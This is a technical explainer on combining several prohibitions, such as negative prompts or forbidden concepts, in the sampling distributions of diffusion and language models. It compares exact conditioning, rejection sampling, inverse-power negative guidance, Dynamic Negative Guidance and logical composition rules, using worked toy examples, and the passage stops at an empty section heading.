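# Can Many Prohibitions Be Combined Reliably in One Sampling Distribution?

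## What does it mean to combine prohibitions in one sampling distribution?

A generative model is a program that produces new images, texts, molecules or other outputs at random, after training on a large collection of examples. A prohibition is a condition that rules out some of these outputs, such as "no people in the picture" or "no obsolete functions in the code". The content it rules out, whether a colour, an object or a phrase, is a forbidden concept. Combining prohibitions means imposing several at once, which should remove all the forbidden content and leave the remaining outputs in the same proportions to one another as before.

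Lists of prohibitions are common. The image generator Midjourney has a `--no` option for leaving things out of a picture, and users can list several items, separated by commas (Midjourney, *No*). Requirements also act as prohibitions, since each one rules something out. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) notes that people in science and engineering want database queries that fit the structure of a given database, or molecules that meet a specification.

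Training a separate model for every list of prohibitions is impractical, because twenty optional prohibitions already allow more than a million lists. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) combines existing models instead, because even one large model is expensive to train or adjust. The hope is to keep one model and add a term for each prohibition during sampling.

### Energies, scores and logits

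Mathematically, a generative model is a probability distribution p over all possible outputs x. Training is meant to bring p close to the unknown distribution behind the examples, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*. Most methods work with one of three related quantities rather than with p directly.

An energy E(x) is a number for each output, lower for more probable outputs:

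p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / C

The constant C is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over every possible output (an integral, for continuous data), and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding the same amount to every energy leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between energies matter. Because the total is fixed, raising the energy of red cars makes them rarer and everything else more common. C is the difficult part, because no computer can sum over every possible image.

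The score avoids that sum. It is the gradient of the log probability density, the direction in which a small change to x raises the density fastest:

score(x) = ∇ log p(x)

Since log C is the same for every x, its gradient is zero and C drops out of the score. Lai and colleagues also show that one can recover the density from the score up to a constant, which normalisation fixes.

Language models use logits. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a logit ℓ(v), an unnormalised log probability, for every token v in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

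p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(u)), with the sum over all tokens u

A logit is thus an energy with the sign reversed. The sum is manageable here because a vocabulary typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*).

All three quantities are on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying probabilities means adding their logarithms. It therefore seems natural to give each prohibition a separate term.

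### From noise to image, from token to text

A diffusion model uses a neural network trained to estimate the random noise that has been mixed into images. Learning to do this amounts to learning the score at each noise level. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the clean image, and the sampler moves part of the way towards that estimate and adds a little fresh noise. The classic version takes about 1,000 steps. The early steps determine the overall layout and the later ones add detail, so a method that steers away from a concept has to begin while the image is still mostly noise.

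A language model picks one token, appends it to the text and computes new logits for the next. In a toy example from *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), the text so far is "The dog chased", and the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for "cat", "ball" and "car" become probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The sampler then draws one of the three at random according to these probabilities. The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible twenty-token continuations for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

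Both kinds of model build an output gradually, but a prohibition usually applies to the finished output. Much of the difficulty in combining prohibitions comes from this mismatch.

### The target distribution

On paper the goal is easy to state. For each prohibition i, let bᵢ(x) equal 1 if the output x respects it and 0 if not. The target distribution is then

q(x) = p(x) · b₁(x) · b₂(x) ⋯ bₙ(x) / Z

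where Z is the total probability that the original model gives to outputs passing every test. If Z is zero, the prohibitions between them forbid everything the model can produce, and there is no target. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, use the same definition for language models and call the result the "gold" distribution.

Multiplying distributions and rescaling the result goes back to *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002), which introduced products of experts as a way to build one strong model from many simple ones. One expert might check that the tenses in a sentence agree, and another that its singulars and plurals do. In the abstract of an earlier report with the same title, Hinton explains that data which satisfy one expert's constraint but violate others are ruled out by their low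 probability under the other experts. A prohibition is the extreme case, an expert whose only values are 0 and 1. Du and colleagues note that the usual methods of guiding a diffusion model towards a label or a prompt are also products of two experts. Later researchers added a form of negation, which Garipov, De Peuter and colleagues (2023) describe in *Compositional Sculpting of Iterative Generative Processes* as dividing one distribution by a power of another. They informally interpret the result as "circle AND NOT green". This division has the same purpose as multiplying by a 0-or-1 test, but it is a different operation.

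A model with only six possible outputs shows how the target behaves. Suppose a user forbids red things and cars.

| Output | Original model | No red | No red, no cars (target) | Penalty sampler | Lopsided sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Red bicycle | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.019 | 0 |
| Blue car | 0.10 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.019 | 0 |
| Blue bicycle | 0.25 | 0.417 | 0.50 | 0.478 | 0.05 |
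| Green bicycle | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.287 | 0.05 |
| Green boat | 0.10 | 0.167 | 0.20 | 0.191 | 0.90 |

Each prohibition alone would remove 0.40 of the probability. Together they remove 0.50 rather than 0.80, because the red car falls under both and its probability can only be removed once. Forbidding cars first and red second gives the same target, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Forbidding red twice has the same effect as forbidding it once, because 0 times 0 is 0 and 1 times 1 is 1. The prohibitions leave the three remaining outputs in their original ratio of 5 : 3 : 2.

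Preserving the relative probabilities of allowed outputs matters most because it keeps what the model has learned about them. Lipkin and colleagues treat this property as what separates proper conditioning from any other way of enforcing a constraint. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model makes "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times more likely than the same sentence about Africa. If both sentences are allowed, the target distribution keeps that factor at exactly 100.

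There is also a sense in which the target is the smallest possible change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(r‖p), measures how far a distribution r departs from p by averaging log(r(x)/p(x)) over samples from r. For any distribution r that produces only allowed outputs, Kim and colleagues derive

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) − log Z

The second term does not depend on r, and the first is zero only when r equals q. So q is closer to the original model than any other distribution that satisfies the prohibitions.

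The target distribution is a good definition of leaving everything else alone, but a user could reasonably want a different edit. Someone who forbids red, for example, may hope for the same pictures in other colours, with blue cars in place of the red ones. In the table, however, cars fall from 0.40 of the original outputs to 0.167 once red is removed, because the freed probability goes to all allowed outputs in proportion to their original probabilities, not to the nearest substitute.

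### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling reaches the target exactly. It draws outputs from the original model, tests each against every prohibition, and returns the first that passes them all. The chance that it returns a given allowed output x on the first draw is p(x), on the second draw (1 − Z) · p(x), and so on. These chances add up to the target, p(x)/Z. The method needs only samples from the model and a reliable test for each prohibition. Such a test is easy to write for a banned word but harder for "fruit" in a painting.

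Rejection sampling needs 1/Z draws on average, a figure that Lipkin and colleagues give for drawing single tokens and that also holds for whole outputs. In the six-output example, Z is 0.5, so the average is two draws. If only one output in a million passes, the average is a million. Hinton recommended rejection sampling as a good way to understand what a product of experts means, but called it typically very inefficient as a way to use one. Whether a faster method can stay exact as the list of prohibitions grows is a hard question, but rejection sampling defines the distribution that method should sample from.

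### Hard exclusion and soft discouragement

The tests bᵢ are hard, meaning that a forbidden output gets probability zero. In energy terms, a hard prohibition adds infinite energy to every output it forbids. For a single token, software can do this by setting the logit to minus infinity before the softmax. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses this method to restrict a model to its most likely tokens. When "ball" is forbidden, the dog chases a cat with probability 0.87 and a car with probability 0.13, and the ratio between the two is unchanged.

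A soft prohibition adds a finite amount of energy, so forbidden outputs become rarer but don't vanish. The penalty sampler in the table divides an output's weight by ten for each prohibition it violates, then rescales. About 4.4% of its samples still contain something red or a car. The order of the prohibitions still doesn't matter, but repeating one now does. If the user forbids red twice, the share of forbidden samples falls to about 2.2%. A list such as "red, scarlet, crimson" therefore penalises much the same outputs three times, whereas under hard prohibitions the duplication is harmless.

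Many tools that look like hard prohibitions are soft, meaning they only make the unwanted output less likely. On an earlier version of its help page, Midjourney showed a still life made with `--no fruit` and described the result as having "fewer fruits". Fine-tuning a language model, which adjusts its weights with further training examples, is also soft. Kim and colleagues note that standard fine-tuning never makes any token's probability exactly zero, so a text that was possible before fine-tuning remains possible, however unlikely.

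### Avoidance and fidelity

The samplers in the last two columns of the table fail in opposite ways. Avoidance is how rarely forbidden content appears in the samples, and fidelity is how closely the allowed outputs keep their relative frequencies from the original model. The penalty sampler sometimes produces forbidden content, but its allowed outputs keep the original 5 : 3 : 2 ratio exactly. The lopsided sampler never produces a car or anything red, but its fidelity is poor because it draws a green boat nine times out of ten.

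The penalty sampler is 0.044 away from the target in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The lopsided sampler is 0.70 away, yet it would rank as the better of the two if we counted only forbidden outputs. In the extreme case, as Kim and colleagues remark, a model that always produces the same allowed text satisfies every prohibition but is useless.

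Avoidance is also much easier to measure than fidelity. A researcher can run a detector over a few thousand samples and count how many it flags. Measuring fidelity requires estimating how often the original model would have produced each kind of allowed output. Realistic images and long texts almost never repeat, so a researcher can't tabulate their frequencies as in the six-output example.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, found the lopsided pattern in a real language model. They asked it to complete a line of code that computes the rank of a matrix with PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model gave 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which the current version no longer offers, 19.21% to its valid replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which is valid but does something else. Then they forbade the obsolete function by deleting illegal tokens at each step.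 By the time "rank" became illegal, the sampler had usually already written "matrix_" and had to finish the name another way. The obsolete function never appeared, but `matrix_power` rose to 57.70%, while the correct replacement was at 20.12%. This sampler made the replacement about a third as likely as `matrix_power`, whereas the target distribution would have kept it about 96 times as likely.

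## Does subtracting a score for each forbidden concept express "none of these"?

The target distribution needs a 0-or-1 test for each prohibition, but image models don't come with such tests. At best they give an estimate of the concept probability p(c|x), the chance that an output x contains the forbidden concept c. For a partly denoised image, this means the chance that the finished picture will contain the concept, given how it looks now. The chance that it won't is 1 − p(c|x), so one prohibition should give

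q(x) ∝ p(x) · (1 − p(c|x))

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling to sum to one. If the concept is a clear yes-or-no property, 1 − p(c|x) is the 0-or-1 test itself.

Subtracting scores leads to a different formula, which divides by the concept probability raised to some power λ:

p(x) / p(c|x)^λ

Both formulas favour outputs that are unlikely to contain the concept, but by different amounts, and the difference grows with the length of the list.

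### Where the division comes from

Du, Li and Mordatch (2020), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, trained a separate energy model for each concept, such as a colour or a position, and defined AND, OR and NOT as operations on the energies. For "c₂ but not c₁", they divided p(x|c₂), the distribution of outputs with the wanted concept, by p(x|c₁) raised to the power 0.01. This subtracts 0.01 times the forbidden concept's energy from the wanted concept's energy. They warned that negation must be combined with a wanted concept, because on its own it has no finite total probability and leads to "chaotic textures".

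Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to diffusion models in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*. Their derivation uses 1/p(c|x) where it should use the probability of "not c". They acknowledged that negation "can be ill-defined", since the opposite of "dark" might be "bright" or random noise.

The attraction of the division is that a diffusion model can compute it cheaply. Bayes' rule says

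p(c|x) = p(c) · p(x|c) / p(x)

Here p(c) is the prior, the share of the original model's outputs that contain the concept. It doesn't depend on x, so it disappears when we take the logarithm and then the gradient:

∇ log p(c|x) = s_c(x) − s(x)

In this formula s is the model's ordinary score and s_c is its score when asked for the concept. Dividing by p(c|x)^λ therefore changes the score to

s(x) − λ · (s_c(x) − s(x))

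This is negative guidance with guidance scale λ, and a negative prompt is the usual way to ask for it. The same network supplies both scores, so a user can forbid any phrase without training anything. For k concepts the sampler subtracts k such differences, which corresponds to

p(x) / (p(c₁|x)^λ · p(c₂|x)^λ ⋯ p(cₖ|x)^λ)

The trouble is already visible with one concept. The table compares the factor by which each formula multiplies an output's original probability, before rescaling.

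| Concept probability | Exact factor, 1 − p(c\|x) | Inverse power, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| one in a million | 1.00 | 3.98 |
| one in a trillion | 1.00 | 15.8 |

Under the inverse power, an output that certainly contains the concept keeps its weight, and every other output gains weight. The outputs in the last two rows are, for practical purposes, equally free of the concept. The exact factor leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged, but the inverse power changes it fourfold, which reduces fidelity without helping to avoid the concept.

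The inverse power of a concept's probability is infinite when that probability is zero. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* that an ideal classifier should assign zero probability to many outputs, at least once little noise remains. The formula therefore makes less sense as the classifier improves.

### The same prohibition, listed four times

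A model whose outputs are single numbers illustrates the effect of subtracting a score for each concept on a list. N(m, v) denotes the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The original model is N(0, 1). A tenth of its outputs belong to the forbidden concept, and those follow N(1, 0.25). The guidance scale is 0.1.

To find the exact target, we take the forbidden tenth away and rescale. Its mean is (0 − 0.1 × 1) / 0.9, or −0.11. For the inverse power, Bayes' rule gives

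p(c|x) = 0.2 · exp(−2(x − 1)² + x²/2)

Dividing N(0, 1) by the 0.1th power of this, k times over, leaves something proportional to

exp(−(1 − 0.3k) · x²/2 − 0.4k · x)

This is a normal distribution with mean −0.4k / (1 − 0.3k) and variance 1 / (1 − 0.3k), provided 1 − 0.3k is positive. The last column of the next table shows how many outputs a detector would flag if it flagged each x with probability p(c|x).

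| Distribution | Mean | Variance | Flagged by a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| Exact target, any number of copies | −0.11 | 0.96 | 8.1% |
| Inverse power, listed once | −0.57 | 1.43 | 6.1% |
| Inverse power, listed twice | −2 | 2.5 | 1.9% |
| Inverse power, listed three times | −12 | 10 | 0.001% |
| Inverse power, listed four times | none | none | none |

With three copies, 99% of the samples lie below −4, where the original model puts about three outputs in 100,000. With four copies, 1 − 0.3k is negative, so the formula grows without limit as x moves away from zero and can't be rescaled into a probability distribution. A user can cause this failure by typing four synonyms for the same forbidden concept.

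If we measured only avoidance, three copies would look nearly perfect, and the exact target would look like the worst of the edited distributions. 8.1% of the exact target's outputs are flagged because, in this example, allowed outputs also fall near 1, and no detector can tell them from forbidden ones.

Repeating a concept does not change the exact target, as in the six-output example. If software mistakenly multiplied by 1 − p(c|x) again for each repeated copy, the error would be much smaller. Two copies would give a mean of −0.20 and three a mean of −0.28. Since the factor never exceeds 1, no number of copies can make the total infinite.

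We can see the cause of the runaway by comparing how hard each formula pushes a sample at different positions. The push is the term that the prohibition adds to the score, and a negative value means a push to the left.

| Position x | Concept probability | Push from inverse power | Push from exact factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.00000002 | −1.00 | almost 0 |
| 0 | 0.03 | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.10 | −0.49 |
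| 2 | 0.20 | +0.20 | +0.50 |

The inverse power pushes ten times harder at −2, where the concept is practically impossible, than at the concept's centre. Koulischer and colleagues found the same pattern in a two-dimensional example with three clusters. Near the forbidden cluster, the ordinary model and the concept model move a sample in nearly the same direction, so the difference between them is small. Far from that cluster, the two directions differ greatly, so the sampler subtracts a large difference where no correction is needed.

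Normally the original model pulls stray samples back. In the one-dimensional example, its pull is −x, towards zero. Four copies of the prohibition add 1.2x − 1.6, for a total of 0.2x − 1.6. This total pushes samples left whenever x is below 8, and the push gets stronger the further left they move.

The sum of the guidance scales over the whole list has to stay below 1/3 here. For a narrower concept, with a tenth of the original model's standard deviation, the limit is about 0.01. One repair is to hold the total constant and divide it among the prohibitions, so that duplicates don't increase it. But each item on a list of twenty would then get only a twentieth of the total, and adding an unrelated item would weaken all the others.

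### When a mild coefficient is enough

These examples are small, and Koulischer and colleagues caution against drawing broad conclusions from them. Natural images are far more complicated than a few normal distributions, and negative prompts are useful in practice. Division can also work well in small examples when the coefficient is mild and the concepts are far apart.

Wang, Xue and Dixon (2026), in *Energy Generative Modeling*, trained two energies on points in the plane. Energy A had four clusters, centred at (±3, ±3), and energy B had four, centred at (0, ±4) and (±4, 0). To get "B but not A", they subtracted 0.35 times A's energy from B's, without retraining. They then ran Langevin dynamics, a sampler that repeatedly moves a point slightly downhill in energy and adds noise. Of 5,000 samples, 4,973 landed within 1.5 units of a B centre and none within 1.5 units of an A centre.

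Avoidance is nearly perfect. The test is less informative about fidelity, because a radius of 1.5 leaves room for the clusters to move. If all eight clusters were ideal normal distributions of the same width, subtracting 0.35 times A's energy would move each B cluster from 4 to about 4.5 units from the origin, and the shift would not show up in the count. Under the same assumption, listing A three times would bring the total coefficient to 1.05 and leave no distribution to sample from.

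In 2020, Du and colleagues tested excluding one colour, and then four, from computer-generated scenes with a central object. A classifier checked the object's colour and position. When they specified only a position, the object had a particular colour in 20.1% of images. Adding "not this colour" cut that by about half, to 9.6%, but the share of objects in the right place also fell, from 98.4% to 87.2%. When they ruled out four colours at once, 98.2% of the images showed the fifth.

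That is a success for a list of four prohibitions, but only one colour was left, so there were no proportions among allowed colours to preserve. The formula also repeated the wanted position with every forbidden colour, as in "this position and not colour 1, and this position and not colour 2", and so on. By their rule for AND, the position's energy enters the sum four times, which keeps the distribution from running away as the list grows. If we repeat the original model in the same way in the one-dimensional example, the mean stays at −0.57 however many copies we add, but the samples become less varied, with the variance falling from 1.43 with one copy to 0.36 with four.

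### Scaling the push by the odds

The exact factor also has a score, and Koulischer and colleagues built their method on it. Differentiating the logarithm of 1 − p(c|x) gives

∇ log(1 − p(c|x)) = −[p(c|x) / (1 − p(c|x))] · ∇ log p(c|x)

The last gradient is s_c(x) − s(x), as before. The guided score is therefore

s(x) − [p(c|x) / (1 − p(c|x))] · (s_c(x) − s(x))

This has the same form as ordinary negative guidance, but replaces the fixed λ with the odds that the output will contain the concept. The odds are 0.01 when the concept's probability is 1%, 1 at 50%, and 99 at 99%. The method, called Dynamic Negative Guidance, therefore pushes samples strongly away from the concept when they are likely to contain it and barely changes the others. It also allows an extra multiplier λ₀ on the odds, though λ₀ should equal 1 for the exact target.

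The odds are small early in sampling, when the image is mostly noise and the concept probability is close to the prior. That may be an advantage, because Ban and colleagues observed that a negative prompt can induce the unwanted concept if it acts too early. *VSF* (2025), a paper on negative guidance for fast image generators, cites this observation.

Sampling from the exact target requires the concept probability itself, whereas ordinary negative guidance requires only the gradient of its logarithm, which does not depend on the concept's prior probability. In the one-dimensional example, the exact target has a mean of −0.11 if the forbidden concept makes up a tenth of the outputs and −0.25 if it makes up a fifth. The inverse power gives a mean of −0.57 in both cases.

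Koulischer and colleagues estimate the probability during sampling. They start from a guess at the prior. At each step the ordinary model predicts the next, slightly cleaner state as μ, and the concept model predicts it as μ_c. Once the sampler has drawn the new state x, the estimate changes according to which prediction was closer:

log p_new = log p_old − (‖x − μ_c‖² − ‖x − μ‖²) / 2σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise in that step. If the new state is closer to the concept model's prediction, the probability goes up. Falls are usually much larger than rises, because a model that knows only cats is badly wrong about a truck, whereas the ordinary model can handle both. To steady the estimate, they shrink the difference to about a fifth or a quarter of its size, in some experiments add a small upward bias, and keep the result between a minimum and a maximum.

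### Removing a class of images

The first test used a one-dimensional mixture of normal distributions, for which Koulischer and colleagues could calculate the true concept probability. With that probability and a multiplier of 1, steering away from the forbidden cluster gave the same distribution as steering towards all the others. Ordinary negative guidance with a scale of 1 missed this target distribution completely. The estimated probability closely followed the true one on average over 100,000 unguided samples.

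They then removed classes, one at a time, from two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles). The removed classes were the digits 0 to 3 in MNIST and aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats in CIFAR10. Each time, the concept model was a network trained only on the class to remove. The comparison included ordinary negative guidance and Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method that adjusts the push separately for each pixel.

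They took three measurements:

- Safety was the share of generated images that a classifier still assigned to the forbidden class, which was about 10% before any guidance.
- Class balance was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classes in the samples and an ideal split, with none of the forbidden class and equal shares of the other nine.
- Quality was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. They computed it from 10,240 generated images and the training images without the forbidden class. Lower is better.

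The results are curves showing how balance and quality change as stronger guidance makes the samples safer. Where almost no forbidden images remained, Dynamic Negative Guidance had the best balance and the best FID for all eight classes. FID tended to get worse as safety increased. Safe Latent Diffusion could reach a better FID only at low safety, for example when 3% of the images still belonged to the forbidden class. Koulischer and colleagues suspect this is because it adjusts pixel by pixel and can therefore remove a detail from one part of an image. Their method, Dynamic Negative Guidance, applies one scale to the whole image, a limitation that *VSF* also notes.

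Class balance measures fidelity, so these tests are more informative than a count of forbidden images. With the digit 0 removed, the sampler produced too many 1s and 7s, the digits least like a 0, and too few 2s and 5s, which resemble it more. Pushing samples away from 0 still pushed them away from similar digits too. Counting classes also can't show changes within a class, such as a shift from white cars to red ones.

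The settings departed from the exact formula. The starting prior was 0.25 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR10, although each class makes up about a tenth of either dataset. The multiplier λ₀ was around 5, compared with roughly 0.5 for the fixed scales of the other two methods. With these settings, the odds work as a well-designed switch for the guidance, but the formula no longer guarantees the target distribution. Every run also removed only one class, so the tests don't show how the method behaves with several forbidden classes.

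In a small trial with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, Koulischer and colleagues tested whether the guidance switches itself off when a negative prompt is unrelated to the scene. They paired each of five prompts with one related and one unrelated negative prompt. For an English breakfast, these were "egg, sausage" and "the view of a skyline". An ideal method would change the picture for the related negative prompt and leave it alone for the unrelated one. They scored each method by how much more similar the guided picture was to the unguided one with the unrelated negative prompt than with the related one. Dynamic Negative Guidance averaged 0.052 and ordinary negative guidance 0.007. In one example, ordinary guidance removed all the people from a medieval feast when the negative prompt was "kids playing football". The researchers didn't check whether the named objects had disappeared,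 and they used different settings for each prompt.

### Getting the probability right

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, object to scaling the push by the odds on two grounds. One is that when the concept probability is close to 1, a small error in estimating it changes the push greatly, since the odds are 99 at a probability of 0.99 and 999 at 0.999. Implementations cap the estimate for this reason, but the cap weakens the push where the output is most likely to be forbidden.

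Their other objection is that the meaning of "not c" can be unclear. In a collection with ten labelled classes, everything that isn't a cat belongs to one of nine known alternatives, but a phrase typed by a user has no such list and may describe some images only partly. It is then unclear what the probability should be, and in their experience the estimate often stays at a middling value that gives no clear signal. Their own method replaces the odds with a score for how strongly the concept is present. If the score is above a threshold, the method makes the smallest change that brings it back down.

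Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, keep the probability and try to estimate it better. They note that the step-by-step update in Dynamic Negative Guidance relies on an approximation whose error has no known bound, and that more computation doesn't reduce it. The same is true of a fixed guidance scale, which also has no clear meaning as a property of the final distribution. They start instead from an explicit target,

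p(x) · (1 − p(c|x))^λ

Here λ describes the result. In the one-dimensional example, λ = 1 gives the mean of −0.11, and λ = 2 and λ = 3 give −0.20 and −0.28, the same means as multiplying by the exact factor two and three times.

To estimate p(c|x), Takagi and Sugiyama run many samples in parallel and train a small classifier on them during sampling. The classifier needs examples of the concept but none of "not c", because the original distribution is a mixture of the two in known proportions, so ordinary samples and samples of the concept together contain the missing information. The method needs the prior, either from the user or from knowledge of the subject. Guided samples no longer follow the original distribution, so the method corrects for this with weighted particles, and the remaining error shrinks as the number of particles grows. On mixtures of normal distributions, the results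 matched those of a sampler that had the true score of the allowed outputs.

### A bounded form of division

There is also a way to keep the division and limit its effect. Garipov and colleagues call it the contrast of two distributions. Suppose someone draws an output at random from one of two models, p₁ or p₂, with equal chances. The probability that x came from p₁ is p₁(x) / (p₁(x) + p₂(x)). Conditioning the mixture twice on the answer "it came from p₁" gives

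p₁(x)² / (p₁(x) + p₂(x))

This is p₁ multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, so the total is finite for any two distributions. A version with adjustable weights has the same guarantee.

Ordinary negation doesn't always produce a valid distribution. Garipov and colleagues prove that dividing one normal distribution by the power γ of another fails when the variance of the first is at least 1/γ times that of the second. They plot this division and the contrast operation for N(−1.25, 1) and N(1.25, 0.5). With γ = 0.1, the two results look much alike. With γ = 0.5, division concentrates the probability below −3, and by their own rule 0.5 is the smallest γ at which no valid distribution exists for this pair.

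If p₁ is the original model and p₂ the forbidden concept, the contrast acts as a soft prohibition. For a clear yes-or-no concept with a prior of 0.1, it makes forbidden outputs eleven times rarer relative to allowed ones and keeps the allowed outputs in proportion. It therefore behaves like the penalty sampler in the six-output example, which divided by ten. In the one-dimensional example, it gives a mean of about −0.38, which is closer to the target's mean than the inverse power gets but still more than three times as far from zero as the target's.

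Users can chain contrasts and always get a valid distribution, but the order can matter. If three outputs are equally likely and a user forbids the first, then the second, the first ends up 0.25 times as likely as the third, and the second 0.31 times as likely as the third. Reversing the order swaps the two numbers. Garipov and colleagues also give a symmetric version, in which all the models share one denominator. With three models, this is p₁² / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃).

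They tested this version on coloured digits. One model generated cyan digits from 0 to 3, another generated 0s and 1s in cyan or beige, and a third generated 0s and 2s in the same two colours. Excluding the other two models' outputs from the first model's should leave only cyan 3s, and the samples showed cyan 3s. Each such combination requires a classifier trained on samples from the models involved.

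A test on molecules gave a weaker result. Garipov and colleagues used three models that build molecules from fragments, each favouring a different property: binding to a particular protein, ease of synthesis, or resemblance to known drugs. They used a stronger form of the symmetric contrast to set the binding model against the other two, then sampled 5,000 molecules. The share that were also easy to synthesise fell only from 29% to 28%. The contrast suppresses outputs that another model is likely to produce, not every output with the property that model favours.

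## When do separate prohibitions combine exactly, and do trained models meet the conditions?

Multiplying the 0-or-1 tests combines prohibitions exactly for a finished output. But a diffusion sampler has to steer while the image is still noisy, when it has only a probability for each concept. To follow the target distribution, it needs the probability that the finished output will contain none of the forbidden concepts. The separate probabilities aren't enough to calculate this, because it also depends on how often the concepts appear together.

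Take two forbidden concepts. Let p₁ and p₂ be their concept probabilities in the current state, and p₁₂ the probability that the finished output will contain both. Then

P(neither) = 1 − p₁ − p₂ + p₁₂

The last term corrects for outputs that contain both concepts, which the two subtractions remove twice. The exact guided score is the model's ordinary score plus the gradient of log P(neither).

### Three answers from the same two probabilities

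If p₁ and p₂ are both 0.45, the probability of both concepts can range from 0 to 0.45, and the probability of neither can range from 0.10 to 0.55. The last column of the table gives the multiple of each concept's direction, s_c(x) − s(x), that the sampler should subtract.

| Relation between the concepts | Both | Neither | Multiple to subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 0 | 0.10 | 4.5 for each |
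| Conditionally independent | 0.2025 | 0.3025 | 0.82 for each |
| Identical | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.82, once |

If the concepts are conditionally independent, each multiple is the odds of that concept alone, 0.45/0.55, so the sampler can apply the odds rule from Dynamic Negative Guidance to each concept separately and add the results. If the concepts are mutually exclusive, like "cat" and "dog" in pictures of a single animal, each multiple is 0.45/0.10, because ruling out cats raises the chance of a dog from 0.45 to 0.82. If the two concepts are the same thing under different names, the sampler should push away from it only once.

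A sampler that always assumed independence would push 5.5 times too weakly against the exclusive concepts and twice as strongly as it should against the duplicated one. These errors can grow as more concepts are forbidden. Suppose a user forbids twenty concepts, each with a probability of 0.04. Under independence, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.44 and each multiple is 0.042. If the concepts exclude one another, the chance is 0.20 and each multiple should be 0.20, nearly five times the value under independence. If they are synonyms, the chance is 0.96 and the multiples should total 0.042, but the independence rule gives a total of 0.83, which is twenty times too much.

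### The rules for NOT, AND and OR

In *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models*, Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues (2026) developed LogDiff, a general method for such calculations. The user writes a logical formula, such as "not red and not a car", and the sampler evaluates it starting with its innermost parts. For each part, it computes the probability that the finished output will satisfy that part, and a direction, the gradient of the logarithm of that probability.

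In the table, a and b are the probabilities of A and B, and d_A and d_B are their directions. For a single concept, the direction is s_c(x) − s(x).

| Formula | Probability | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| not A | 1 − a | −[a / (1 − a)] · d_A |
| A and B, independent | ab | d_A + d_B |
| A or B, independent | a + b − ab | [a(1 − b) · d_A + b(1 − a) · d_B] / (a + b − ab) |
| A or B, mutually exclusive | a + b | (a · d_A + b · d_B) / (a + b) |

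In the cat and dog example, "neither a cat nor a dog" means "not (cat or dog)", so the OR rule applies first and the NOT rule second. The OR rule for exclusive concepts gives "cat or dog" a probability of 0.9 and a direction equal to the average of the two concepts' directions. The NOT rule multiplies that average by −0.9/0.1, or −9, which gives each concept's direction a weight of −4.5.

Alesiani and colleagues prove that the rules give the correct probability and direction for the whole formula under these conditions:

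- The two parts of every AND are conditionally independent.
- The two parts of every OR are either conditionally independent or mutually exclusive.
- The probabilities are exact, change smoothly with x, and lie strictly between 0 and 1.
- All of this holds at every noise level and in every state.

The proof goes from the single concepts outwards: if the results are correct for the parts, each rule makes them correct for the combination.

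The last condition is demanding because it must hold even near the start of sampling, when the state is almost pure noise and contains almost no information about the finished output. At that stage, the concepts must be independent across everything the model produces. The six-output example fails this requirement. Red things and cars each make up 40% of its outputs, so if the two were independent, 16% of outputs would be red cars, but the actual share is 30%. Multiplying the separate probabilities of "not red" and "not a car" gives 0.36 for "neither", but the true value is 0.50.

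Concepts that are independent across finished outputs can become dependent given a noisy image. A faint smear might be a thin 1 in a bright colour or a thick 8 in a dark one. Learning the digit would reveal something about the colour, even though the training data pairs digits and colours at random.

The rules also have a version for models that choose each new state from a set of probabilities instead of following a score. To exclude a concept with probability π, the sampler subtracts π times the concept model's probability for the next state from the ordinary model's probability, then divides by 1 − π. If π is 0.45, the concept model gives a next state probability 0.4, and the ordinary model gives it 0.2, the new probability is (0.2 − 0.18)/0.55, or about 0.04. The result is never negative if both models are exact, but it can be if they are estimates. For example, if the concept model gave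 0.5 instead, the numerator would be −0.025.

### Which lists are easy to combine

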